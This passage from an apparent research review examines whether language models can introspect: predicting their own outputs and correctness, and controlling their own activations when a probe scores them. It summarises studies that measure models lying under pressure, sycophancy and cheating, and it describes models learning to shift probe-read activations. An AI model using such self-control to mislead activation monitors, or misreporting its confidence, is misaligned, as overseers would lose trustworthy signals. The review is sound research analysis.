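One reason for caution is that the questions were about English, not about the model. A model might assign a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence than to a grammatical one because the ungrammatical sentence uses more common words, and still answer correctly that the grammatical one is better English. Its answer would then disagree with its probabilities, but it would not be a failed attempt to report them.

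The test for self-access is also stricter than it looks. Suppose a model does read its own probabilities, but noisily, so that ΔMeta has a correlation r with its own ΔDirect. If the noise is unrelated to model B, and s is the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect scores, the expected correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities is

r × s

If r is 0.2, the correlation is 0.18 for a near-copy with s = 0.9 and 0.20 for the model itself, where s = 1. Both results lie on the same straight line, so controlling for similarity would leave no extra advantage for the model itself, even though it had direct access. Finding no extra advantage therefore doesn't rule out noisy access. However, models from other families fitted A's answers better than expected from their similarity to A, which suggests the answers drew mostly on knowledge of English that all the models share.

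Song and colleagues give two possible reasons why they found no self-prediction advantage when Binder and colleagues did. Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, and their only control for similarity was giving both models the same training examples. The second point is fair, but even if a near-copy of Llama 70B predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama did, Llama could still be getting its predictions from its own processing. The near-copy might succeed by simulating itself and arriving at the same answer.

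### Can a model tell its sampling temperature?

The dispute over sampling temperature involves a similar comparison. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, and it usually denied having one. They had more success when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and correctly answered "high". They offered these as examples of what introspection in their lightweight sense could look like, and didn't measure how often the model was right.

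Song and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the grammar study, did measure this. In their first experiment, described in an earlier section, the answers depended largely on whether the prompt asked for a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. In a second experiment, they took sentences that four models had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared the writer's own judgement of the temperature with that of the same model reading the sentence in a separate conversation and that of a different model. None of these judgements was more accurate than guessing, and the writer had no advantage.

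The writers were at a disadvantage because they gave their judgements at the temperature under test, which made those judgements more random at high settings, while the readers always used a temperature of 0. But there was never much reason to expect a writer to do better, since a reader sees the same tokens. Comșa and Shanahan note that any model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier text.

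### The 2026 studies

Naphade and colleagues compared models without fine-tuning them and found that, averaged over four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks make up a benchmark of 796 items called Introspect-Bench. In one task, the model predicts a particular word of its answer to a creative writing prompt. In another, it reads a text it produced and chooses, from several paraphrases, the question that led to the text. In a third, it writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself, which must guess the word.

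The other models had not trained on the target's behaviour, so they had much less information about it than the predicting models in Binder and colleagues' experiments. If every model simply worked out its own answer and gave that as its prediction, each would still predict itself best. The result shows that models are fairly consistent with themselves, but it can't show that another model trained on the target's behaviour would predict it less well.

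In the fourth task, the researchers gave models 196 ethical dilemmas and asked them to predict, without reasoning in writing, what they would decide after reasoning step by step. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were. But asking a model to predict a careful decision may simply make it judge more carefully, which would explain the result without introspection. The researchers' analysis of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation. They found that the request spread the model's attention more evenly over the prompt, which they think leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

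In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used well-informed outsiders and a harder task. They had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". These experiments produce questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the model's description.

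To test for privileged access, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about themselves and about each other. Each training set had 23,944 examples, and each model was then tested on more than 1,300 new questions. Each model answered questions about the other as well as the other answered them about itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations but had no training on either model's behaviour, did about as well or slightly better. Apparently, a strong model could get as much from reading the text as the two models got from having written it.

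Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues (2026), who found a self-advantage with the same two models in a narrower task, predicting whether their answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints with a different pair of models. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits before it can use any privileged signal, and a varied task may require more examples for this than the researchers had.

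In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as lying under pressure, discriminating or cheating on tasks. They ran nine evaluations on 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of many exam subjects. The researchers then correlated the estimates with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would mean no relationship.

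| Information available | Model predicts itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its own record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, from an outside analyst with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, when asked about AI agents in general |

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, may owe part of its lead over the models to greater skill at interpreting a record, at least compared with the smaller ones. However, the models were also no better at using their own records than at using other models' records. When they saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The frontier models in the study showed no clear improvement over the smaller ones in knowledge specific to themselves.

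A model's small advantage in predicting itself reveals little about self-knowledge if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that in the test of general capability, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. In tests of whether agents follow company policies, the figure was as high as 97%, yet models still predicted themselves poorly. However, they had to predict their behavior in long interactions after seeing only the opening situation.

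When models estimated harmful behaviour from a description, asking them about themselves rather than about AI agents in general consistently lowered their estimates, by 15 percentage points. This bias can't explain the low correlations on its own, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves a correlation unchanged. It can explain them where a model answered 0% to everything, as some did.

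Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on the kind of question they were trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. Binder and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing predictions with the behaviour of the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues tried to keep Qwen3-8B's behaviour stable by penalising changes in its ordinary responses during training. The responses hardly changed, but the predictions didn't improve.

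### Explanations that help others predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by testing explanations instead of predictions. They had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar case, such as an older patient with the same symptoms. They did this with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

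gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

To test whether self-knowledge contributed, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5). Most of the models could reason before answering, so their explanations may have drawn on reasoning that wasn't available to the other model. Gemma 3 doesn't reason before answering and still had an advantage, though its advantage was the smallest of the five.

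The replacement explanations came from other models explaining their own decisions, which they may have made for different reasons. If one model diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age and another because of chest pain, the second model's explanation would be a poor guide to the first model's decisions. This would be true even if neither model had privileged access and each only described the considerations it found most persuasive. A near-copy of the first model, or a model that had studied its decisions, would be a better source of replacement explanations. Even with explanations from these other models, most of the benefit remained. For GPT-5, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

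### Why the results differ

| Study | Trained to predict itself? | Task | Comparison | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | Property of a short answer | Different model trained on the same behaviour | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama 70B |
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | Reaction to "Are you sure?" | Different model trained on the same behaviour | None |
| Song and colleagues (grammar) | No | Judgements about sentences and words | Other models, including near-copies | None beyond similarity |
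| Song and colleagues (temperature) | No | High or low temperature | Models reading the same sentence | None |
| Naphade and colleagues | No | Words, dilemmas, paraphrases and clues | Other models with no training on the target | Yes, on average |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Yes | Effect of editing a prompt | Different model trained on the same behaviour | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | No, in the main tests | Rates of behaviour | Other models' behaviour | 0.02 in correlation |
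| Mayne and colleagues | No | Explanation of a decision | Explanations from other families | 1.7 to 4.3 points |

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the pattern. Naphade et al. and Mayne et al. found an advantage without fine-tuning, and Karvonen et al. fine-tuned their models but found no advantage. Fine-tuning evidently helped Binder et al.'s models, perhaps by teaching them to work out an answer and then extract a property from it. Binder describes the training as bringing out an ability the models already had, since more examples didn't improve their predictions.

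The task seems to matter more. The largest advantages appeared when a model could work out its answer in a single pass through its layers. Predicting a reaction to pressure or the effect of an edit requires the model to imagine at least two responses, which are often long. Blandfort and Pawar similarly argue that the second letter of an answer may be present in the activations as the model reads the question, but a rate, such as giving in to pressure 30% of the time, isn't present in any single pass. A model could report that rate only by generalising from what it has learned about itself or about AI systems, and an outsider can do the same.

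How much a model's advantage means depends on the outsider it is compared with. Naphade and colleagues' outsiders knew nothing about the target, and Mayne and colleagues' outsiders weren't trying to explain it. Binder and colleagues' outsiders had studied the target's behaviour, so their result is the best evidence here that a model can predict itself better than an informed observer can. But those outsiders were different models with different habits, and none of these studies trained a near-copy on the target's behaviour. If self-simulation explains the advantage, one model should predict another more accurately the more often they give the same answers, and a near-copy should predict the target almost as well as the target predicts itself.

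## Does a model know whether its answer will be correct?

Suppose a model predicts that it will answer "What is the capital of France?" correctly and "Who came third in the 1911 Lyon chess championship?" incorrectly. Both predictions will probably be right, but so would those of someone who had never used the model, because almost everybody finds the first question easy and the second hard. Accurate predictions of this kind may reflect only the difficulty of the questions.

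Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) already raised this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the starting point for later work. They trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. A model with 52 billion parameters gave itself an 18% chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer, the estimate rose to 78%. The increase is sensible, but anyone who saw the article would also have raised their estimate of the model's chances.

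To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's average P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. B's averages were 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on the others. If P(IK) measured only a difficulty common to both models, both would have given higher estimates to the same group of questions.

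The differences are small, though, and a model could produce them by learning which topics it does well on, which anyone with its past results could also learn. The researchers therefore also trained each model to predict the other's results. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random question the model gets right than to a random one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. B predicted A's results as well as A did (0.863 each), but A predicted B's results less well than B did (0.846 against 0.872).

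### Shortcuts in the question

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) identifies several features of questions that help a probe predict errors without giving it any information about the model's knowledge. One is topic, since a model that is strong in science and weak in history will fail more history questions. Another is the answer format, because guessing gets at least half of yes-or-no questions right and almost no open-ended ones. Incomplete answer keys can also help the probe. If a key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to this type of question are often marked wrong.

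To estimate the combined effect, Seo and colleagues recorded which questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly. They then fed the questions to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million weights, and trained a classifier to predict Llama's results from sBERT's vectors. sBERT is too small to store much factual knowledge and has no access to Llama's activations, so they treat the classifier's score as the contribution of the question. They subtract it from the score of a probe on Llama's own activations:

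model's contribution ≈ score from Llama's activations − score from sBERT's vectors

On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.888 and the sBERT classifier had 0.826, a difference of 0.062. On a split where the test topics never appeared in training, the two scores fell to 0.703 and 0.576, and the difference grew to 0.128.

The researchers think the probe relies more on information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. The difference may also have grown because an sBERT score of 0.826 left the probe little room to do better. Some of the remaining difference could come from the question. For instance, a small encoder may not capture how obscure a particular name is, while another large language model would.

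### A stronger model as the outsider

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used large language models as the outsiders. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When shown Llama's responses, Qwen correctly predicted whether they were right 84.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for Llama itself. The researchers attribute the gap to Qwen knowing more of the answers, which let it spot more of Llama's mistakes.

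In a follow-up test, the predictor saw only the question, not the response. Qwen was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama's answer would be correct, and Llama was 77.6% accurate at predicting this about itself. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so neither predictor clearly beat the baseline of always predicting a correct answer.

AUC is more informative here because a predictor gains nothing by always giving the same answer. On Llama's results, Qwen scored 0.753 and Llama itself scored 0.747. On Qwen's results, Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama scored 0.732. Qwen was therefore slightly better at predicting both models, and averaged over the two targets, self-prediction scored only about 0.01 higher than cross-prediction.

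Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for smaller models in predicting their own correctness either. They conclude that predicting correctness is mostly a general skill, which a model learns from records of right and wrong answers. As evidence, they compared two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on the records of eight models and the other only on Qwen3-8B's record. The first copy predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness more accurately (83.4% against 81.4%), but it also had about eight times as many training examples.

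### Probes on two models' activations

The best evidence for private information about correctness comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the other models' activations for the same questions. Each probe was trained to predict whether the original model would answer correctly, using activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

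The researchers think of an activation h as having two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part contains information that any model could get from the question, such as its topic. The private part contains facts about this model's own processing that affect whether it succeeds, such as whether it has recalled the answer. The symbol ⊕ means the activation holds both parts, though nobody can observe them separately. If only the public part predicts correctness, a probe on another model's activations should predict correctness as well as a probe on the model's own, or better if the other model represents the question better.

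On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer mathematics questions correctly. On factual questions, only Gemma's own activations gave an advantage. But they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private information. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Because Gemma and Llama usually succeed together, activations showing that Gemma is about to recall the answer also help to predict Llama's success. Gemma's private information can therefore substitute for Llama's in making that prediction.

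They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUC of a model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, in a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B.

| Model to predict | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
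|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

In the main experiment, without the larger model, the advantage was statistically significant for all three models on all three factual datasets. It was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable around layers 10 to 15, and then grew. The researchers think this reflects each model's retrieval of facts from memory. There was no advantage in mathematics at any layer.

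They describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which is not a difference of five points in AUC. It is the share of the possible improvement that a model's own probe achieves over the outside one:

share = (own AUC − outside AUC) / (1 − outside AUC)

If the outside probe scores 0.500 and the model's own scores 0.534, the share is 0.034 / 0.500, or 6.8%. The published differences and shares imply that the three smaller models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements. These scores are averages that include early layers with almost no signal, but even at the best layers the probes were far from reliable.

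### Does choosing disagreements handicap the outsider?

The test on disagreements penalises outside probes by construction. A probe that read perfectly from Gemma's activations whether Gemma would be right, and gave that as its prediction for Llama, would be correct on 80% of all the factual questions. It would be wrong on every disagreement, because there Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong. An outside probe therefore does worse on these questions the more accurately it picks up Gemma's own success.

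Ashuach and colleagues chose not to retrain the probes on the disagreements, because an outside probe could then succeed by detecting that Gemma would fail and predicting that Llama would succeed. That is a good reason, but the opposite problem remains. A probe trained on all the questions learns that the two models usually succeed together, and it still relies on that pattern when tested on the disagreements.

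They do answer a related objection, that disagreements are unusually hard questions and that probes on a model's own activations may work better on hard questions for some unrelated reason. They argue that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes' performance fell much more. This doesn't resolve the selection problem, which would also make the outside probes' performance fall more.

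The handicap probably can't explain the whole result, however. It arises only if Gemma's activations contain information about Gemma's success in particular, beyond what the two models share, so it presupposes some of the model-specific information that the test is looking for. The mathematics results also help, because the researchers selected disagreements there in the same way and found no advantage. (The probes had less to find in mathematics, since the models went on to write up to 2,048 tokens of working after the point where the probes read their activations.)

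Each probe can also be compared with chance, which is 0.5. Difficulty that both models share does little to predict which of them will be right, so a probe that detects only shared difficulty should score about 0.5 on disagreements. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best-layer results imply roughly 0.56 for its own probe and 0.48 for the best outside one. Most of the difference comes from Gemma's own probe scoring above chance, and a smaller part from the outside probe scoring below it.

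A fairer test would weight the training questions so that Gemma's success carried no information about Llama's. An outside probe would then gain nothing by predicting Gemma's success, but could still learn which topics Llama is good at. Until someone runs such a test, the results are decent evidence of a small amount of model-specific information about factual recall, but they don't rule out that an outsider with Llama's record could learn it too.

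Much of the signal comes from the names in the questions. Probes on the model's activations kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets when the questions were reduced to their names and nouns. Familiarity with a name can differ between models, but much of it reflects how famous the name is.

### What correctness probes pick up

A probe that predicts correctness may instead be detecting whether the model believes its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. To separate belief from correctness, Lu compared wrong answers that the models endorsed with correct answers that they rejected. A model might, for example, endorse a wrong answer by answering that 14 × 14 is 197 and then answering yes when asked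 whether it believed this.

A direction that tracks correctness should give higher scores to correct answers the model rejected than to wrong answers it endorsed. Lu found directions in one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the directions tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the models had to judge it, so the scores predicted the later judgement. Lu notes that this doesn't establish privileged access, because the judgement may depend on cues such as how familiar or fluent the answer seems.

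Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on pairs of attempts, one correct and one incorrect, after the first 48 tokens and before either had stated an answer. A probe on the model's activations identified the correct attempt in 71% of 237 pairs. A simple classifier given only the words in those tokens identified it in 76%.

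Results vary a good deal between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes of models' activations with classifiers that used the prompt's words, length, topic and similar features. For Qwen3-1.7B, activations added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy on a new set of factual questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two established sets, more than twice Qwen's gain on the same sets. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while published accounts of the other models don't describe such training. This might have strengthened the signal in Llama's activations. But prompt features are a weak baseline for what an outside observer could predict, and a classifier using another language model's activations might account for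 much of Llama's gain.

### Signals that the model doesn't report

Even a perfect correctness probe wouldn't show that a model knows when it is right. The researchers train the probe on thousands of labeled answers to find a direction in the activations that tracks correctness. The model has no access to the probe, and its own processing may never use that direction. Ashuach and colleagues didn't ask their models for predictions, so their result is about information in the activations, not self-reports.

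Probes are often more accurate than a model's stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected that a model was working from a corrupted intermediate step, while its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

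Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the cause of this gap in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They found one direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second direction, almost perpendicular to the first, tracked the model's stated confidence. They conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it. The angle alone doesn't prove this, because readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together. Height and weight, for example, are perpendicular axes on a graph, yet taller people tend to be heavier.

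A model's output probabilities can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's output probabilities did nearly as well, at 0.89, because it favoured "YES" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt.

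This task concerned logic, but a model asked "Will you get this right?" could fail in the same way. Its "yes" might be uninformative even if the probability it gave to "yes" tended to be higher for questions it could answer than for those it couldn't. Xiao and colleagues allowed for this by using the probability of "yes" and measuring AUC, which depends only on how the predictor ranks the questions. They still found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself.

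## Can a model change its own activations when the text is fixed?

Ji-An and colleagues designed a reporting task in which a model has to predict a label computed from its own activations. They also gave the model a label and tested whether it could produce matching activations.

The prompt again starts with labeled sentences, up to 256 of them. The user then tells the model to imitate the behaviour of label 0 or label 1 without copying any of the examples. In the explicit control task, the model writes a new sentence. In the implicit control task, the researchers fill in the reply with a random sentence from the dataset, so the model doesn't choose the words. In both tasks, they project the activations for the reply onto the direction that defined the labels. A model that follows the instruction should produce higher projections when imitating label 1 than label 0. The researchers balanced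 the runs so that each group of sentences carried each label equally often, which cancels any reaction to the digit "1" itself.

They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

d = (mean projection for label 1 − mean projection for label 0) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the projections within each condition. If the means are 3 and 1 and s is 4, then d is 0.5. With normally distributed projections, a random one from the label-1 runs would then exceed a random one from the label-0 runs 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the instruction had no effect. With a d of 2, it would do so 92% of the time.

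In Llama-3.1-8B, explicit control increased with more examples. It was strongest on the moral direction and stronger on early principal components than on late ones. Implicit control followed a similar pattern but was much weaker, with effects close to zero in the early layers. On the moral direction, both kinds of control were generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations beyond their normal range.

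However, the models controlled the intended component imprecisely. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on that component by the average effect on all components. In the explicit task, this ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. They infer that the controllable part of the activations has between 32 and 128 dimensions. But they also found that prompts targeting an early component usually changed it less than prompts targeting other directions did. This is less surprising if the model was imitating a group of sentences, and so changing many properties at once, than if it was steering along the chosen direction.

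### Writing a kind sentence

Aoki and colleagues object that a model can succeed at explicit control just by continuing the pattern in the examples. If the sentences with label 1 describe decent conduct, the model can write "I carried my neighbour's shopping upstairs". Its activations will then project strongly onto the moral direction, because that is how it represents sentences about kindness. Anyone who had read the examples could have written that sentence, and it would have produced the same projection in the model. Ji-An and colleagues accept that the generated words account for much of the effect, which is why they included the implicit task.

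Filling in the reply removes the choice of words, but it doesn't fix all the text. If c is everything that comes before the sentence s, the activations for the sentence are

h = f(c, s)

The researchers hold s constant, but c includes the instruction to imitate one label or the other. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the model may plan a reply about kindness, and that traces of this plan may remain in its activations while it processes the words the researchers substituted. The projection would then shift even if the model had learned nothing about the direction beyond what any reader could learn from the examples.

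Instructions can affect how a model processes a fixed sentence. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) used a task from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked 25 open models to copy a sentence, such as one about a crowded bus, while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread. The instruction raised the projection of the activations onto the concept's direction in all 25 models. When told not to think about bread, most models had roughly the same projection as with no instruction. Both instructions contain the word "bread", so the word's presence alone doesn't explain the difference. No model could confine the concept to a particular layer on request.

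A commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the researchers' forum post about the study, argued that a model might just be representing its task, with bread as a side topic, and that this is weaker than controlling its activations. The researchers replied that such a representation was broadly what they wanted to measure. On either view, the prompt tells the model what to change. The harder test is whether a model can learn what to change from a score.

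### Fifty turns with one sentence

Aoki and colleagues told models to maximise a score while replying with the same sentence on every turn. After each of 50 replies, the model received a score from 0 to 100 with no explanation of where it came from. The design follows a kind of human neurofeedback in which volunteers try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing which brain activity controls its size.

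The number came from a probe on the model's activations, which gave a probability p that the sentence was positive, morally acceptable or true, depending on the dataset. The researchers used three scoring rules. The first rewarded a high p with a score of 100p, rounded down. The second rewarded a low p by subtracting that score from 100. The third gave random scores. If p was 0.62, the model saw 62 under the first rule and 38 under the second. A model that could control the relevant activations should raise p under the first rule and lower it under the second.

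They tested two Llama and two Qwen models at five layers each, with about 250 sentences from each of three datasets. For film reviews, they chose neutral sentences so that p could move either way. They also asked the model to judge the sentence after every turn, for instance as positive or negative, in a side conversation that didn't affect the session.

With film reviews at the middle layer, p and the share of positive judgements rose under all three rules, including random scoring, so a rise alone was not evidence of control. The researchers therefore tested whether the final values were higher when they rewarded a high p than when they rewarded a low one. They ran 120 tests across two measures (activations and judgements), and 45 were significant after correction for multiple testing. Each cell below covers ten tests.

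| Model | Film reviews | Moral conduct | True and false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Every effect was small, with d below 0.5 for the activations and a similar measure below 0.5 for the judgements. Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations didn't help, as 38 of the 120 tests were significant after they were told this.

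Twenty-four of the 60 tests on activations were significant. But the tests were one-sided, so a p-value close to 1 means that the activations moved in the wrong direction, and at least 11 of the 60 p-values were above 0.99. The scores evidently affected how the models processed the sentence, but often not in the way the instructions required.

Four of the 24 successes may not show control either. They came from the output of the first layer, where the model has combined each token only with the context-free vectors of earlier tokens. A shift there can reflect the different digits in the two conversations, but is unlikely to reflect a strategy that the model worked out from them.

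The film reviews have a further problem, because a high score is good news. If p drifts upwards, as it did at the middle layer, the scores shown to the model rise when the researchers reward a high p and fall when they reward a low one. Rising scores might make the conversation more cheerful and falling scores might make it gloomier, which would separate the two conditions just as control would. This could help explain why more than half of the significant results came from film reviews.

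Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models didn't show reliable control. They add that success on their task would be enough to establish the ability, though failure doesn't rule it out. The claim about success seems too strong for the sentiment scores unless an experiment also separates the effect of good news from the effect of control.

### When another model writes the sentences

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues separate three ways in which a model might move its score:

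- It may learn from the earlier scores which sentences score well.
- It may choose sentences by using access to its own activations.
- It may process a given sentence differently, whoever wrote it.

Only the last two involve control over its own activations.

In their first experiment, one model (the writer) wrote a sentence on each turn, and the researchers computed the score from the activations of a model (the subject) as it processed that sentence. The writer received the score and tried to make the next one as high, or as low, as possible. Each of five models wrote for all five, including itself, over 20 turns. For every session, the researchers also ran a matching control with random scores and subtracted its results to remove changes unrelated to the feedback.

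The researchers used 42 measurements of the subject's activations. Six were ordinary probes for sentiment, morality and truth. They designed the other 36 to be hard to guess from the text, which was also why Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral judgements. Some of these were directions among the lower-ranked principal components, and some lay in the part of the activations that a separate text encoder couldn't reconstruct. Others measured how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. The researchers rescaled each measurement so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences.

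By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its score by an average of 24 points in the intended direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its score by 11. The average change for the other three models was within one point of zero. Obvious meanings can't account for all of Gemma's result, because the six ordinary probes would have contributed only about 14 of the 24 points even if Gemma had moved each of them by 100.

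These shifts might look like evidence of access to activations, but a model could also achieve them by being good at the game, or because its activations are easy to move. Baldelli and colleagues estimated both influences from the 20 pairs in which the writer and the subject were different models:

expected shift = m + a + b

Here m is the average shift, a is the writer's skill relative to the other writers, and b is how easily the subject's score moves relative to the other subjects. Suppose m is 6, and a model has an a of 12 as a writer and a b of 3 as a subject. It should then move its own score by 21 points without special access. If it moved the score by 30, the extra 9 would suggest that it had used information the other writers lacked.

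None of the five models significantly exceeded its expected shift. Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores about as much as their own. They had apparently learned from the scores which sentences worked, even for measurements chosen to be hard to guess. The comparison relies on an estimate from 20 pairs, so it could miss an advantage from access, but any such advantage would have to be small compared with the skill the writers showed without it.

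A subject that changed how it processed sentences would do so whichever model wrote them, so the formula would count this as sensitivity. But the scores of Gemma and Qwen barely moved when two weak writers, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, wrote the sentences. If Gemma and Qwen had been controlling their own processing to any great extent, their scores should have moved even with weak writers.

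### With the sentence fixed

The second experiment directly tested whether models can control their own processing. On each of 30 turns, Baldelli and colleagues filled in the same sentence as the model's reply and showed the model the resulting scores. They used ten models, 40 sentences and the same 42 measurements. Because the model generated no text, it could not raise its score by choosing better words.

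They measured control as

(real − random, when aiming high) − (real − random, when aiming low)

where "real" is the score in a session with real feedback and "random" is the score in sessions with random feedback. If real feedback raises the score by 3 points when the model aims high and by 2 when it aims low, the result is 1. Any effect that doesn't depend on the goal cancels out.

Three of the ten models showed an effect, of 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The effects in the other seven were within 0.2 points of zero. Those seven included Qwen3-32B, which also had the fewest significant results in the study by Aoki and colleagues. In Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted, and it was much larger two thirds of the way through the layers than one third of the way. Gemma's effect appeared only towards the end, and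 only when the prompt described what the score measured.

These figures are even smaller than they look next to the 24 points that Gemma achieved by writing. The 24 points is the shift towards a single goal, while the 1.8 points is the gap between sessions with opposite goals, so the average shift towards each goal is 0.9 points.

### What a small effect establishes

The effects in the two Qwen models show that a score can move even without a choice of suitable sentences. These models processed identical sentences slightly differently depending on the goal and the scores they had been shown, and on average the difference was in the direction of the goal.

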